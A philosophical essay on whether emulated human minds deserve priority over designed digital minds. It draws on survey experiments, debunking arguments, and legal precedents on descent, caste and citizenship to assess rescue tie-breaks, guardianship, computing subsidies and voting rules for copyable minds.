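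All six studies recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared 1,510 Americans from Prolific with 1,099 from a more representative panel. The Prolific group showed less moral concern for AI, averaging 2.51 against 2.94 on the survey's index, and demographic differences explained very little of the gap. The general public may therefore be somewhat kinder to humanlike robots than these experiments suggest. But being comfortable with such robots in a shop is very different from choosing whom to save, and none of the six studies included an emulation.

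### Humans, pigs and chimpanzees

Psychologists have studied rescue choices mostly with animals. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) uses several such tasks to compare language models' answers with people's. In one task, a boat carries one human and another carries 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs or pigs, and other versions reverse the numbers. These choices don't measure *w* directly, because most people also think that a pig has lower moral status than a human. If someone would save the human over ten pigs but not over a hundred, the resulting figure of between 10 and 100 mixes a judgement about status with any loyalty to their own kind.

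A better task involves a human and a chimpanzee who are dying of the same illness when there is medicine for only one. The researchers vary the patients' mental abilities, and in some versions make them equal. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reviews work of this kind and reports that people think humans deserve more protection even when the animal has greater mental abilities, and even when the human can no longer suffer. The paper suggests that the simplest explanation is that people favour humans just for being human, though it can't completely rule out that they are responding to some other valuable property that only humans have.

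These experiments separate the effect of species from that of intelligence, but they can't show whether participants favour humans out of loyalty or because they believe humans have higher status. A participant who thinks every human life is sacred will give the medicine to the same patient as one who thinks she owes more to her own kind. Asking participants what a visiting Martian doctor should do would help to distinguish these motives, since humans are not the doctor's own kind.

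The preference also depends on what is at stake. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (Myers, Preston and Sanborn, 2025) reports three studies with 472 people, who thought it worse to torture an animal than to kill it. With human victims, the difference shrank or reversed. How much mind people attributed to each victim partly explained this, but it didn't account for their aversion to the loss of human lives. Species mattered less in their judgements about suffering. If people felt the same way about digital minds, they might insist that Joan and Corin get equal protection from pain and still want the technician to move Joan first.

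### Copied brains and other AIs

Only a few studies compare emulations with other AIs. Lucius Caviola, a social scientist at Cambridge, and Ali Ladak did so in the experiments behind *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, which had 3,455 participants in all. Caviola describes the main one in a podcast interview, PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*. More than a thousand Americans imagined meeting a new colleague, who was friendly and a little shy, on a video call in the year 2100. They learned only afterwards that she was an AI, and then rated how far she had real feelings, from 0 to 100. Caviola recalls that a human scored close to 100, an ant perhaps 45, ChatGPT about 10, and the colleague barely more than ChatGPT.

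Other groups of participants heard more about her, and each new detail came on top of the earlier ones:

- all the experts agree that she is conscious;
- the participant has talked to her every day for a year and grown very close to her;
- she is an exact digital copy of a human brain;
- she has a robotic body that nobody could tell from a human one.

Each addition raised the average rating. With her brain copied exactly, she still scored slightly below the ant, and with a body she matched it. The largest effect came from a somewhat different story, in which the AI is a childhood friend whose neurons surgeons have replaced one at a time with chips. Even she scored closer to the ant than to a chimpanzee. Participants disagreed widely, though, with many giving very low ratings and many others giving high ones.

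The group that heard about the copied brain also heard everything the previous group had, so the difference between the two groups isolates the effect of the copying. But copying a brain gives a mind both a human origin and a brain's internal organisation. No group heard about an AI that engineers had built from scratch with the same organisation, so the experiment can't show which of the two affected people's judgements. The case of the childhood friend adds decades of shared history, and she keeps her biological body. The participants were also judging whether these minds had feelings, not whom they would save.

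Ratings of this sort don't predict behaviour very well either. Caviola describes to PRISM another experiment, which he ran with Carter Allen and Joshua Lewis, where Americans could earn an extra five cents by pressing a button that made a chatbot beg them to stop hurting it. Most rated its capacity to suffer at or near zero, yet on average they pressed the button only about 1.4 times in three rounds. Many explained that pressing it seemed wrong anyway, or that they didn't want to be that type of person.

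To test partiality itself, researchers would have to tell people that Joan and Corin have equally rich feelings, equally decent values and equally safe habits, and differ only in that Joan's mind came from a scan. They would then ask people to choose between a repair that gives Joan twenty years and one that gives Corin somewhat more. Someone who chose Joan when Corin would get twenty-one years, but switched to Corin at twenty-five, would have a *w* between 1.05 and 1.25. The researchers would also need to ask what Vera, the designed mind on the day shift, ought to do. If people thought that she too should favour Joan, they would be ranking the patients by status rather than showing partiality.

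### What a preference can justify

Even if most people had a *w* of 1.2 for emulations, it wouldn't follow that they were entitled to it. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* separates the empirical claim that people favour humans from the moral question of whether species justifies it, and the same distinction applies here. Still, philosophers often treat intuitions as evidence. The judgement that Ruth may save her brother ahead of two strangers is an intuition, and the accounts of kinship try to explain it. So perhaps a widespread feeling that Joan comes first is evidence of a reason to save her.

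A debunking argument, of the kind Hopster considers promising, is meant to block this inference. An intuition is good evidence only if we would be less likely to have it if it were false. Creatures that favoured their own group probably did better than those that didn't, and upbringing then strengthened the tendency. Those causes would have given us a preference for humans whether or not we had any special reason to favour them, so the preference is no evidence either way.

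The obvious reply is that all partiality has evolutionary origins. Parents who didn't care whether their own children lived left fewer descendants, and evolution explains a mother's love at least as well as it explains loyalty to the species. If the origin discredits the technician's preference for Joan, it also discredits Nell's. Hardly anyone will accept that, so an evolutionary origin can't be enough to discredit a preference.

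The reply defends against refutation, but it doesn't give the technician a reason for the preference. Without either intuition, Nell can still point to her upbringing, her promises and forty years of affection, while the technician has much less to point to. The debunking argument therefore does most damage to preferences supported by little besides intuition, such as a preference for strangers' emulations.

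Evolution can't have produced a preference for emulations as such, because none of our ancestors met one. Any preference it did give us presumably responds to signs of a fellow human, such as a voice, a joke or a story about childhood, and Corin can show at least some of these.

A judgement that changes with the judge's interests is more suspect than one with an ancient cause. In the last study by De Freitas and colleagues, 519 people read about robots that were physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans. One group was also told that the robots worked in radioactive mines and died there. That group's moral concern averaged 35 out of 100, compared with 51 among people who read nothing about mines (*d* = 0.57). They also rated the robots as less able to understand that they were being harmed, which accounted for about a quarter of the drop in concern. Reading that the robots wore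 out naturally had no such effect. Every group read the same description of the robots' minds, so the likeliest explanation is that people think less of a mind when somebody benefits from its death. If a hospital saves money by neglecting Corin, its staff should be wary of their impression that he matters less than Joan.

A defender might answer, with Williams, that loyalty to humanity needs no further reason. Barnett asks in reply why, once we give up equal consideration, we should be partial to the species rather than to the people now alive or to ourselves. He thinks loyalty to the present generation favours faster AI development, because new medicine might save people who would otherwise die of old age. A defender can be loyal to both his species and his generation, but then he has to say how much weight each loyalty may have. He can't settle that by the strength of his feelings, since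 most people feel more strongly about their own survival than about humanity's.

The technician could at least find out what her feeling is based on by imagining that the hospital discovers somebody swapped the two files years ago. In that case, Corin came from the scan, and engineers designed Joan, including her childhood memories. If the technician would still want to move Joan, her preference was never based on descent from a human.

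## Laws that ranked people by descent: the objection from past exclusions

If the technician would still choose whichever mind came from the scan, then she cares about descent itself, and that will alarm some people more than a muddled feeling would. Legislatures have sorted people by ancestry before. Critics can argue that laws that gave people different rights because of their parentage did serious wrong, and that a rule that puts Joan before Corin because her mind came from a human brain also sorts by parentage. On this argument, the rule is wrong too unless a defender can point to a difference that removes the wrong.

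Whether this argument applies to the defender depends on what was wrong with the old laws. If they were wrong only because they treated people as inferior, it doesn't apply, because he affirms that Joan and Corin have equal worth. If all public sorting by ancestry is wrong, his position is wrong for the same reason.

In *Human supremacy as posthuman risk*, Estrada (2020) makes the comparison with a deliberately provocative term, "human supremacy", modelled on "white supremacy". He uses it for the view that public policy should systematically privilege human interests, and applies it to the treatment of AI. But he also repeats a warning from critics of the animal rights movement that activists who liken livestock to slaves are careless with a painful history, because defenders of slavery likened enslaved people to livestock. The same caution applies to Corin. He suffers nothing like what enslaved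 people suffered while he waits behind Joan for a repair, and the analogy concerns the kind of rule that makes him wait.

### Bond or free

In December 1662 the Virginia General Assembly passed *Negro womens children to serve according to the condition of the mother* to settle doubts about whether the children of Englishmen and Black women should be slave or free. The act made every child born in the colony "bond or free only according to the condition of the mother". English common law normally gave a child its father's status, and in 1656 Elizabeth Key, the daughter of an enslaved woman and an English planter, had won her freedom partly on that ground. After 1662 a child in her position could no longer claim freedom through her father, and any children a planter had with a woman he owned added to his workforce.

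The rule did harm because it determined who could own whom, although it contained no claim about anybody's worth. Every child also has two lines of descent, and the assembly chose the one that suited the owners.

A legislature that wanted to rank digital minds would face a similar choice. Joan descends from one human being through a scan. Corin, if engineers trained him on human writing, descends in a looser sense from many people. To favour Joan, the legislature would have to decide that the scan counts and the writing doesn't. A company could profit from that decision if it could own a designed mind and each copy took the status of its original, because it could then add to its property as fast as it could buy servers to run more copies.

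### Caste and the word "descent"

Three centuries later, the United Nations' *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination* (1965) listed "descent" alongside race, colour, and national or ethnic origin. It defines racial discrimination as any distinction, exclusion, restriction or *preference* on these grounds that has the purpose or effect of impairing the equal enjoyment of human rights in public life. Because the definition includes preference, a state can discriminate by favouring one group even if it bears no ill will towards the others, and because it covers effects, good intentions are no excuse. Corin couldn't invoke a treaty about human rights, but the definition is a considered attempt to identify what is wrong with using ancestry in this way.

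In *General Recommendation XXIX on Article 1, Paragraph 1, of the Convention (Descent)* (2002), CERD, the committee that monitors the treaty, takes "descent" to mean more than race and to include caste and similar systems of inherited status. India argued that caste falls outside the treaty, but CERD kept to its reading. Bajoria (2025), in *Caste discrimination, international human rights, and Hinduism*, argues that this approach is still inadequate for caste, so a category that lawyers developed for one injustice may fit another badly.

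The committee's list of warning signs is still useful. Communities that suffer this kind of discrimination often can't change their inherited status or leave inherited work. They may also face segregated housing and schools, limits on whom they can marry, debt bondage, and talk of pollution or untouchability.

Corin meets the first of these conditions, because nothing he does will give him a human donor. If the law also forbade him to leave pharmacy work, or made him work off the cost of his training, his position would begin to look like caste. A rule that only gave Joan the repair in an exact tie would meet none of the other conditions. But to apply even this rule, a public body would have to investigate descent, since nobody could tell from Corin's work that he had no donor. CERD recommends that states act against employers who investigate the descent of job applicants.

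### A trustee election in Hawaii

In 1996 Harold Rice, a citizen of Hawaii, applied to vote for the trustees of the Office of Hawaiian Affairs, a state agency that ran programmes for people of indigenous descent. The form included the declaration "I am also Hawaiian", which he crossed out. His ancestors had lived in Hawaii before the United States annexed it, but the state turned him down because only people with an ancestor there in 1778, the year Captain Cook arrived, could vote.

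The case reached the US Supreme Court as *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000). Hawaii argued that its test concerned where someone's ancestors had lived on a certain date, whatever their race. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, answered that ancestry can be a proxy for race and was one here. He added that a law demeans people's dignity when it judges them by their ancestors and not by their "own merit and essential qualities". Seven of the nine justices found for Rice, two of them on narrower grounds.

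Kennedy recalled a literacy test for voters that Oklahoma introduced in 1910. It exempted the descendants of anyone entitled to vote on 1 January 1866, when hardly any Black Americans could. The exemption didn't mention race, but the Court struck it down in 1915. A state could easily write the same rule for digital minds by making them all sit a civics exam but exempting any whose donor had once been on the electoral roll. The rule would exempt Joan but not Corin, even though it never mentioned designed minds.

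Justice Stevens dissented because he thought the majority had misjudged Hawaii's purpose. Historians estimate that 200,000 to 300,000 people lived on the islands in 1778. By 1878 the native population had fallen to about 47,500, largely through introduced diseases. In 1893 American forces helped to overthrow the Hawaiian queen, and Congress apologised for this a century later. Stevens saw no invidious discrimination in trying to compensate indigenous people and preserve their culture. He also pointed out that voters statewide, most of whom had no indigenous ancestry, had approved the agency in 1978.

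Justice Breyer agreed with the result, but for a different reason. A person could qualify with one indigenous ancestor out of 500, which he thought made membership unreasonably broad. He preferred tests closer to actual belonging, such as whether an Alaskan village regards someone as a member.

In *Davis v. Guam* (2019), the Ninth Circuit applied *Rice* to a plebiscite on Guam and found the same defect. Rolnick argues in the Yale Law Journal that *Rice* relies on a shallow idea of race as a fixed biological fact, and that such reasoning has become the most intractable threat to Indigenous rights.

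Kennedy's principle about dignity would condemn any public priority for Joan that rested on her origin. But the principle may be too broad. If judging people by their ancestry always demeans them, then countries all over the world demean people when they decide citizenship by descent.

### Citizenship by parentage

Nearly every state gives citizenship to at least some children because a parent is a citizen. The 1965 convention allows such rules as long as they don't discriminate against a particular nationality. A defender of priority for emulations can therefore point to citizenship laws, which sort people by descent but which hardly anyone compares with slavery or caste.

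Some philosophers compare birthright citizenship with other inherited privileges. In "Aliens and Citizens" (1987), Joseph Carens likened citizenship in a rich democracy to feudal rank, because people are born to it and it greatly improves their chances in life. Ayelet Shachar's *The Birthright Lottery* (2009) compares it with inherited property, especially entailed estates, which had to stay in a family line. Shachar would tax the advantage for the benefit of people born in poorer countries. She would also open citizenship to anyone with a genuine connection to the country, a principle she calls *jus nexi*. Corin could apply under that principle immediately.

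Rainer Bauböck defends citizenship by descent, but wants it to depend on parenthood rather than blood, so that adopted children inherit it too. He argues that the rule helps families stay together when they move between countries and prevents some children from being stateless. Carens, in his later book *The Ethics of Immigration*, also accepts that a citizen's baby should usually be a citizen, because the baby will probably grow up in the society. This reason weakens with each generation that lives elsewhere.

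Italy has been arguing about citizenship by descent since 2025. Its old rules let citizenship pass down a family line without limit. Several courts had asked the Constitutional Court to impose limits, and *Iure sanguinis e discrezionalità legislativa* explains that it refused because the choice belonged to the legislature. By then the government had issued an emergency decree. The new rule treats people born abroad who hold another nationality as never having been Italian, unless they applied by 27 March 2025, a parent or grandparent had only Italian citizenship, or a parent lived in Italy for two years after becoming Italian and before they were born. Buckley (2026), in *The global battle for Italian citizenship rights just got a potential lifeline*, reports that the change affected millions of descendants overnight, many of whom had already spent thousands of dollars tracing their ancestors.

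The Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 63/2026* (2026) concerned eight Venezuelans descended from a man born in Turin in 1837. He became Italian when the country unified in 1861, and later emigrated to Venezuela, where he died. A court in Rome had recognised some of his other descendants as Italian in 2023. These eight filed their claim on 28 March 2025, one day after the cutoff.

In April 2026 the judges upheld the new rule. In its summary of the decision, the Corte costituzionale (2026) describes the people as a community whose members have effective ties to one another. It treats the rule as preventing the Venezuelans from ever becoming citizens, not as taking away citizenship they had. *Cittadinanza iure sanguinis e diritto dell’Unione* criticises the decision, partly because nobody examined how the change would affect each person.

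In July the judges asked the European Union's Court of Justice whether EU law permits the rule, although in *Rinvio pregiudiziale interpretativo alla Corte di giustizia* (Corte costituzionale, 2026) they repeated their view that it does. Scotti (2026), in *Cittadinanza iure sanguinis*, asks whether they were having second thoughts. Six days after the referral, Italy's highest ordinary court published a decision on a separate point, holding that a child born with two nationalities does not automatically lose the Italian one when a parent naturalises abroad. Zampano (2026), in *Italy's highest court strengthens citizenship claims by descendants of Italian emigrants*, expects the decision to help many families.

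Like Ruth's separated brother, the Venezuelans have clear descent but no shared life with the people they claim to belong to. If citizenship depends on effective ties, distant descendants have a weaker claim to it, but residents who have such ties and no Italian grandparent have a stronger one. Corin, for example, has worked in the same pharmacy for ten years. The Italian restriction also makes nobody stateless, because it applies only to people who have another nationality, whereas a law that kept Corin out would leave him with no country.

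Citizenship by parentage is a poor precedent for the defence. It is easiest to justify when parentage predicts a shared life and newcomers have another way to become citizens. A law that favoured emulations because of their origin would give designed minds no other way to gain the same status.

### Is patriotism like racism?

In "Patriotism Is Like Racism" (1990), Paul Gomberg argues that anyone who rejects a preference for their own race should also reject a preference for their own nation. He objects even to Stephen Nathanson's "moderate patriotism", which combines special concern for one's own country with respect for everyone else. Someone could describe a moderate racism in the same words. For example, an employer could respect everybody's rights, wish all races well, and still give white applicants the job when the choice is close.

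Nathanson replies that racism typically involves contempt for outsiders or a denial of their basic claims, and that special affection need not involve either. This distinguishes the patriot from a bigot, but less clearly from the employer, who despises nobody. Defenders of national partiality can add that compatriots maintain schools, courts and hospitals together, which gives them a reason to favour one another that shared skin colour doesn't. People can also join a nation by moving there, learning the language and taking an oath.

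Both replies help Corin more than they help Joan's defender. Corin helps maintain the hospital and could take the oath, but he couldn't become an emulation however long he lived there. In this respect, preferring human-derived minds is more like preferring one's own race than like patriotism.

### Who already has the advantage

In *Families, Nations and Strangers*, Scheffler discusses what he calls the distributive objection to special duties. Members of a close group already enjoy the benefits of belonging to it. If they also acquire special claims on one another's help, outsiders fall further behind, which seems especially unfair when the members were better off to begin with. This objection applies even if nobody is racist. Scheffler doesn't think it shows that special duties are an illusion, but he thinks people who believe in both equality and loyalty have to live with a real conflict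 between them.

Small preferences can have large effects. A hospital career might consist of five contests, from a first training place to a seat on the board, each between an emulation and an equally able designed mind. One contest in ten is an exact tie, and the hospital gives every tie to the emulation. If the two sides split the other contests evenly, emulations win 55% of all contests. An emulation then has about a 5.0% chance of winning all five, and a designed mind has about a 1.8% chance. If equal numbers start out, nearly three emulations will reach the board for every designed mind, although the hospital never preferred a weaker candidate.

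The objection also helps to explain why, as Williams observes in *The Human Prejudice*, many people, especially those of a critical disposition, oppose group loyalty in dominant groups but support it, "up to a point", in subordinate ones. Williams calls it a good question why they do so, but does not answer it. Part of the answer may be that when poor people favour one another, help goes to those who have less, whereas when rich people do so, it goes to those who already have more. Dominant groups can also write their loyalties into rules that everyone else has to obey.

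A persecuted minority can lie about its neighbours too, though, and its weakness doesn't excuse everything it does. Williams adds that people who respect such loyalties may still distrust the coercive rhetoric, the lies about differences and the violence that often accompany them.

### Four differences, with emulations in power

In a hypothetical country, rich people scanned themselves before they died, kept their fortunes, and now hold most of the seats in parliament. Designed minds do most of the work. Parliament passes a law requiring public repair services to give an emulation's interests a weight of 1.5. A defender might point to four differences between this law and the old ones.

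He could begin by saying that parliament has affirmed the equal worth of designed minds in the law's preamble. That affirmation has some value because it spares them an insult and gives reformers words to quote later, as abolitionists quoted the Declaration of Independence. But the Virginia rule would have enslaved children even with a preamble affirming their equal worth.

He might next say that human descent, unlike race or gender, is a real and valuable tie. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* gives this kind of answer to the comparison with racism. But white Virginians also had real ties to one another, through marriages, churches and old friendships. Those ties gave them reasons to visit each other when they were ill, but no right to enslave anyone else's children. The Virginia rule even overrode the real tie between a father and his child. In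 Joan's case, the repair service would check for a scan record, which is a poor guide to whether she has any tie to the people paying for the repair.

The defender's best reply is that the law respects baseline claims. Nobody owns Corin, he can vote and sue, and the service will repair him when it has the capacity. If all this is true, the law is very different from the act of 1662. But people disagree about what the baseline includes. The 1965 convention lists public health, medical care, housing and education among the rights that people should enjoy without racial distinction. If the baseline includes equal treatment in public hospitals, a weight of 1.5 violates it. The defender could limit the baseline to life, liberty and a vote, but then many of the twentieth century's segregated hospitals and schools would also have satisfied it.

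Finally, he could say that emulations have never dominated designed minds, so the law doesn't revive an old humiliation. A sign giving white customers priority would have taken on a meaning from its surroundings that a new rule about scans might lack. But by 1662 English colonists had held Africans in Virginia for only about four decades, and the act helped create the history that later made such signs so cruel. Designed minds would also enter a society that has already imagined machines as slaves. Estrada cites Ruha Benjamin's example of a 1957 magazine article that cheerfully promised readers the return of slavery by 1965, with robots as the slaves.

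So in this country only the third difference has much force, and it protects the law only if the baseline does not include equal treatment by public services. The distributive objection also applies, since the extra weight goes to minds that already own most of the country.

### The same test with emulations as a weak minority

Now suppose that only a few thousand emulations are left. They run on old software that is expensive to maintain, and designed minds operate the servers and win nearly every election. Parliament reserves 1% of public machines for emulations, because most of them would otherwise shut down within a year.

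All four differences look better in this case. Nobody will suspect the designed minds in parliament of thinking emulations superior. The emulations' tie to one another may be close and practical, since few other people remember how to maintain their software or what it was like to have a body. Designed minds keep the other 99% of the machines, and emulations cannot dominate them. Scheffler's objection has little force, because the help goes to those who have less.

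The reserve resembles the Hawaiian agency that Stevens defended. The 1965 convention also allows special measures for groups that need protection, provided that the measures don't lead to separate rights and that they end once they achieve their purpose. By that standard, parliament could keep the machines in reserve until somebody found a cheaper way to run the old software.

But the reserve is justified by need, and parliament uses human descent only to identify the minds in need. Early designed minds that depended on equally obsolete hardware would have the same claim to a share. Stevens could also appeal to the land Hawaiians had lost and the government Americans had helped to overthrow. Emulations could make a similar argument only if they had a history of mistreatment. And even given Hawaii's history, the majority in *Rice* didn't let the state restrict a public vote by ancestry.

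It also matters which group holds power. Emulations could be few and poor while biological humans still controlled the courts, the army and the electricity. If those humans passed a law favouring Joan, Corin would face a dominant group acting through a small one, and the first test would be the right one. Powerful groups also tend to describe themselves as threatened. A parliament of emulations might say it needed special protection because designed minds could one day outnumber emulations, so it's safer to ask who controls the machines now. It also helps to ask whether people outside the favoured group would approve the law, as most of those who voted for Hawaii's arrangement in 1978 were outside the group it favoured. If designed minds would vote for the reserve, it probably isn't a device for keeping them down.

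### Which kinds of priority the analogy condemns

The analogy shows that exclusionary priority in basic rights is wrong in both countries. A law that let emulations own property or vote but denied this to designed minds would repeat the worst feature of the old laws. The emulations' weakness wouldn't excuse it, because they could have secure machines without taking away Corin's vote.

How strongly the analogy counts against weighted priority depends more on circumstances. If emulations or their human allies hold power, a public body that gives Joan's interests more weight adds to an existing advantage on the basis of a status Corin can never acquire, and the analogy is a strong objection. If emulations and their allies are both weak, extra help for emulations can be fair as a temporary remedy, provided it is open to any other mind with the same need.

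One technician who moves Joan in an exact tie is not acting much like the people who wrote those laws. A standing order for every hospital, school and employer to break ties the same way is more serious, because the same side would lose all five of five tied contests.

The analogy doesn't apply to Nell's priority for her mother. Corin's friends may put him first in the same way, and nobody needs a particular ancestry to have a friend. The analogy also doesn't show that a modest private fund for emulations is wrong. But if emulations came to own most of a country, never died, and made gifts only to one another, Corin would have a complaint even though each gift was innocent. A tax like the one Shachar proposes for inherited citizenship would address that complaint better than a ban on the gifts.

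## A charter that gives emulations priority: from private loyalty to public rules

Private donors may favour emulations with their own money, within limits, but some of them will want parliament to do the same with public money and public power. Suppose that biological humans hold most of the seats in a country's parliament, and that some members propose a charter with five clauses:

1. In an emergency, public technicians must move an emulation before a designed mind with an equal claim.
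2. An emulation's relatives may act as its guardians, and it may inherit from them and from its donor. Designed minds may have neither guardians nor inheritances.
3. The state will subsidise computing for emulations only.
4. Emulations may vote, and designed minds may not.
5. Emulations may sue in their own names, and designed minds may not.

The sponsors point out that hardly anyone objects when Nell puts her mother, Joan, who is an emulation, ahead of Corin. They want the state to give every emulation the same priority.

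### Whose permission it is

Nell may buy a spare machine, hire an engineer and tell him to move Joan first. He has no tie to Joan, but he is acting for Nell with Nell's property, so her permission covers what he does. The technician at the public hospital is acting for everyone the hospital serves, with machines that Corin's taxes helped to buy. Nell can't pass on to the technician the reasons she has as Joan's daughter.

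The public has ties to particular minds, and the sponsors could say that the technician should act on those ties because the public employs her. She would then have to count each mind's friends and relatives. After ten years in a busy pharmacy, Corin might easily rank above Joan, and an emulation with no living family would come last. Hospitals don't rank human patients by how many visitors they get, and it would be cruel to rank digital patients that way.

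Nell's partiality is also easier to accept because the public service is impartial. She can leave Corin and rush to her mother with a fairly clear conscience, since somebody else has the job of looking after him. If that person also has orders to put Joan first, Corin may have nobody to help him.

Some public servants take sides. A public defender works for her client and against the prosecution, but the rule that provides her is impartial, because the state offers a defender to any defendant who needs one. The charter's sponsors would have to show that an impartial rule could also justify their preference for emulations. For most of the clauses it can't, because only emulations can benefit from them.

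### The reply that states favour their members

The sponsors could reply that states already favour their own citizens, an example Shulman and Bostrom use in sketching the defence. Shulman and Bostrom also mention contractarian theories, which base moral rules on what parties would agree to, given what each can offer or withhold. Under some of these theories, humans with great power over digital minds might be entitled to a correspondingly large share of resources. Shulman and Bostrom warn that weighting people's claims by their bargaining power comes "perilously close" to the view that might makes right. The contractarian argument wouldn't help the charter either, since Joan depends on other people's electricity as much as Corin does and has no more to bargain with.

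The appeal to membership is a better argument, but it supports favouring members over outsiders, whereas the charter ranks residents who obey the same laws and pay the same taxes. A health service that treats citizens before foreigners still gives all its citizens equal priority. The charter would put Ines, the emulated dentist from abroad, ahead of Corin as soon as she arrived. Making human descent a condition of citizenship wouldn't help, because Corin could then object to that condition.

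Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any arrangement that protects one kind of mind by asking whether we could endorse the same measure among non-digital minds in similar circumstances. Here, we can compare emulations to people conceived in the usual way, and designed minds to people conceived through IVF. A law that let only the first group vote would be outrageous, but a law that let a daughter act as guardian to her sick mother would be fine as long as it applied to both groups.

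### A thousand places

The rescue clause seems the mildest of the five because it applies only when claims are equal. In a hypothetical case, a flood is about to reach a data centre that runs 1,000 emulations and 1,000 designed minds. A second site has room for only 1,000 of them, and every mind stands to lose twenty years.

In a fair lottery, each mind has a 50% chance of a place, and each group gets about 500 places. About 95% of the time, the emulations would get between 478 and 522. Under the charter, emulations get all 1,000. The technicians would have given every designed mind's life its full weight in every comparison, but they would have filled the places the same way if they had thought designed minds were worth nothing.

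This happens because a tie-breaking rule decides the whole outcome, however weak the reason behind it. Pugh and colleagues thought partiality for humanity might be just strong enough to break ties, but if it were a thousand times stronger, the same 1,000 emulations would fill the second site. Multiplying interests by a weight doesn't help. If an emulation's twenty years count 1.1 times as much, they count as 22, which is always more than 20, so the emulations again take everything.

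Parliament could instead give emulations a better chance in the lottery. With a weight of 1.1, each emulation would have 1.1 times a designed mind's chance of a place (52.4% against 47.6%), so about 524 emulations and 476 designed minds would survive. In general, a weight of *v* gives emulations about 1,000 × *v*/(1 + *v*) places, so even a weight of 10 would leave about 91 for designed minds. A weighted lottery therefore lets a weak reason have a small effect. But partiality gives officials no reason to favour emulations, so they should hold the fair lottery.

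One technician who favours Joan in one tie also reduces Corin's chance from 50% to nothing, as a sponsor might object. But different rescuers have different loyalties, so somebody who loses one tie may win the next, whereas Corin loses every time under a standing order.

Officials create ties when they measure need roughly, so the sponsors can't say that exact ties are too rare to matter. Suppose the claims at the data centre do differ, and the service sorts them into five bands of need, each with 200 emulations and 200 designed minds. The top two bands fill 800 of the 1,000 places, and the 400 minds in the third band compete for the last 200. If emulations win those ties, they get 600 places and the designed minds get 400. With a single band, emulations would get all 1,000, so an official could favour them just by measuring need more crudely.

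There might be a good reason to move emulations first on a particular night. If the designed minds had recent backups and the emulations had none, the emulations would have more to lose. But then the claims aren't equal, and a designed mind without a backup should also go first. The first clause therefore fails as a preference for human descent.

### Guardians and heirs

The second clause has more to do with real relationships. Suppose a fault leaves Joan unable to manage her money, and a court appoints Nell as her guardian. Nell is suitable because she is partial to Joan, and the court is relying on that partiality to get Joan looked after, without ranking Joan above anyone else.

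Digital minds may badly need this sort of protection. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could imprison, mistreat or copy a digital mind inside a private computer without anybody else knowing, and they suggest an equivalent of child protection services. A designed mind is as exposed to this as an emulation, and less likely to have a relative who notices. If Corin has lived in Nell's house for twenty years, she is the obvious guardian for him as well. The laboratory that built him also has a duty to him, but a court should hesitate to appoint it as his guardian if it could profit from his illness.

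Inheritance depends partly on whether Joan is the pharmacist or somebody new. If she is the same woman, she doesn't need to inherit her own house. If she is a new person, the pharmacist could still have left it to her in a will. Where there is no will, a legislature has to guess what the dead person wanted, and most people who pay for a scan presumably want the emulation to have something to live on. Bostrom and Shulman think there is at least a respectable case that people can benefit after death from having their wishes carried out. That would give parliament a reason to protect Joan's inheritance out of respect for the pharmacist, and the same reason to let Nell leave her house to Corin.

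Copies complicate this. If Nell and ten copies of Joan divided the estate equally, Nell would get one-eleventh. If the ten copies shared a single heir's portion, she would get half. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances might hold some rights collectively, such as intellectual property rights, and inheritance rights seem a natural addition.

So partiality can support most of the second clause, as long as parliament deletes the ban on designed minds. The clause would then give people a right to look after and provide for those they are close to.

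### Paying for computing

Emulations may be expensive to run, since their programs have to reproduce a brain that nobody designed for a computer. Suppose an emulation needs ten units of computing a month and a designed mind needs one. Running all 2,000 minds from the data centre would take 11,000 units a month, and the state can afford only 5,500.

Equal shares would give each mind 2.75 units. Designed minds would have more than they needed, while emulations could run for only about a quarter of the month. Parliament could instead run every mind for half the month. Each emulation would then receive ten times as much computing as each designed mind, without officials asking about any mind's ancestry.

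A state that cared only about running as many minds as possible would object to giving emulations priority, because the same resources could run more minds of other kinds. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the same problem when comparing biological humans with digital minds. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year, there would be a strong argument for giving it to the digital minds. But they note that people commonly accept using extra resources to protect minorities who need them. Their examples are the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

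Most of those examples support a subsidy based on need. Like the reserve of public machines, it would have to be open to equally needy designed minds. It would also need a limit, because no state can promise to run every copy that people might make. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. They expect societies would then restrict reproduction, perhaps by issuing permits or requiring parents to deposit enough money to support each child. The same conditions could apply to someone who wanted a tenth Joan or Corin.

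The third clause therefore needs a reason other than partiality, and that reason would extend the clause beyond emulations. If computing became so cheap that the subsidy cost designed minds almost nothing, they might not object to a small preference for emulations, but few emulations would then need it.

### Votes and copies

The sponsors have a serious argument for limiting votes. A rich candidate could make 10,000 designed minds that shared her opinions and register them before polling day. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate their production.

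But the candidate could also scan herself and make 10,000 emulations. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves exactly, constitutions would change to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most clones. A creator might have to share her vote with her copies. They think a similar rule could be acceptable for digital minds that can copy themselves.

People who argue online about AI rights disagree about what copying implies. Some think it would be disastrous to give full moral weight to powerful AIs that can multiply at will. They add that humans evolved alongside each other but build AIs, and so could build ones that don't want full moral weight. Their opponents answer that human uploads could flood the electorate with copies just as easily, so the problem can't come from being built. They also deny that a being stops mattering because its claims would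 be inconvenient. The first side accepts that uploads raise the same problem, and would either make copying expensive or have near-identical copies share the moral weight of one being.

Both sides can therefore agree that if copying is unlimited, not every copy can have a full vote. Dividing Joan's moral weight among her copies is much harder to defend, because each copy has baseline claims of her own.

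One proposal from the opponents would give each distinct AI model one share, to divide among its instances and successors. Although this sounds fair, it could exclude nearly all designed minds without mentioning them, much as Oklahoma's literacy test excluded Black voters without mentioning race. Suppose the 1,000 emulations in the data centre come from 1,000 donors, while the 1,000 designed minds are instances of five models. If each donor and each model had one vote, emulations would have 1,000 votes and designed minds five. Making a model's instances share a vote would be as odd as making ten copies of Joan share one after twenty years of separate jobs and friends.

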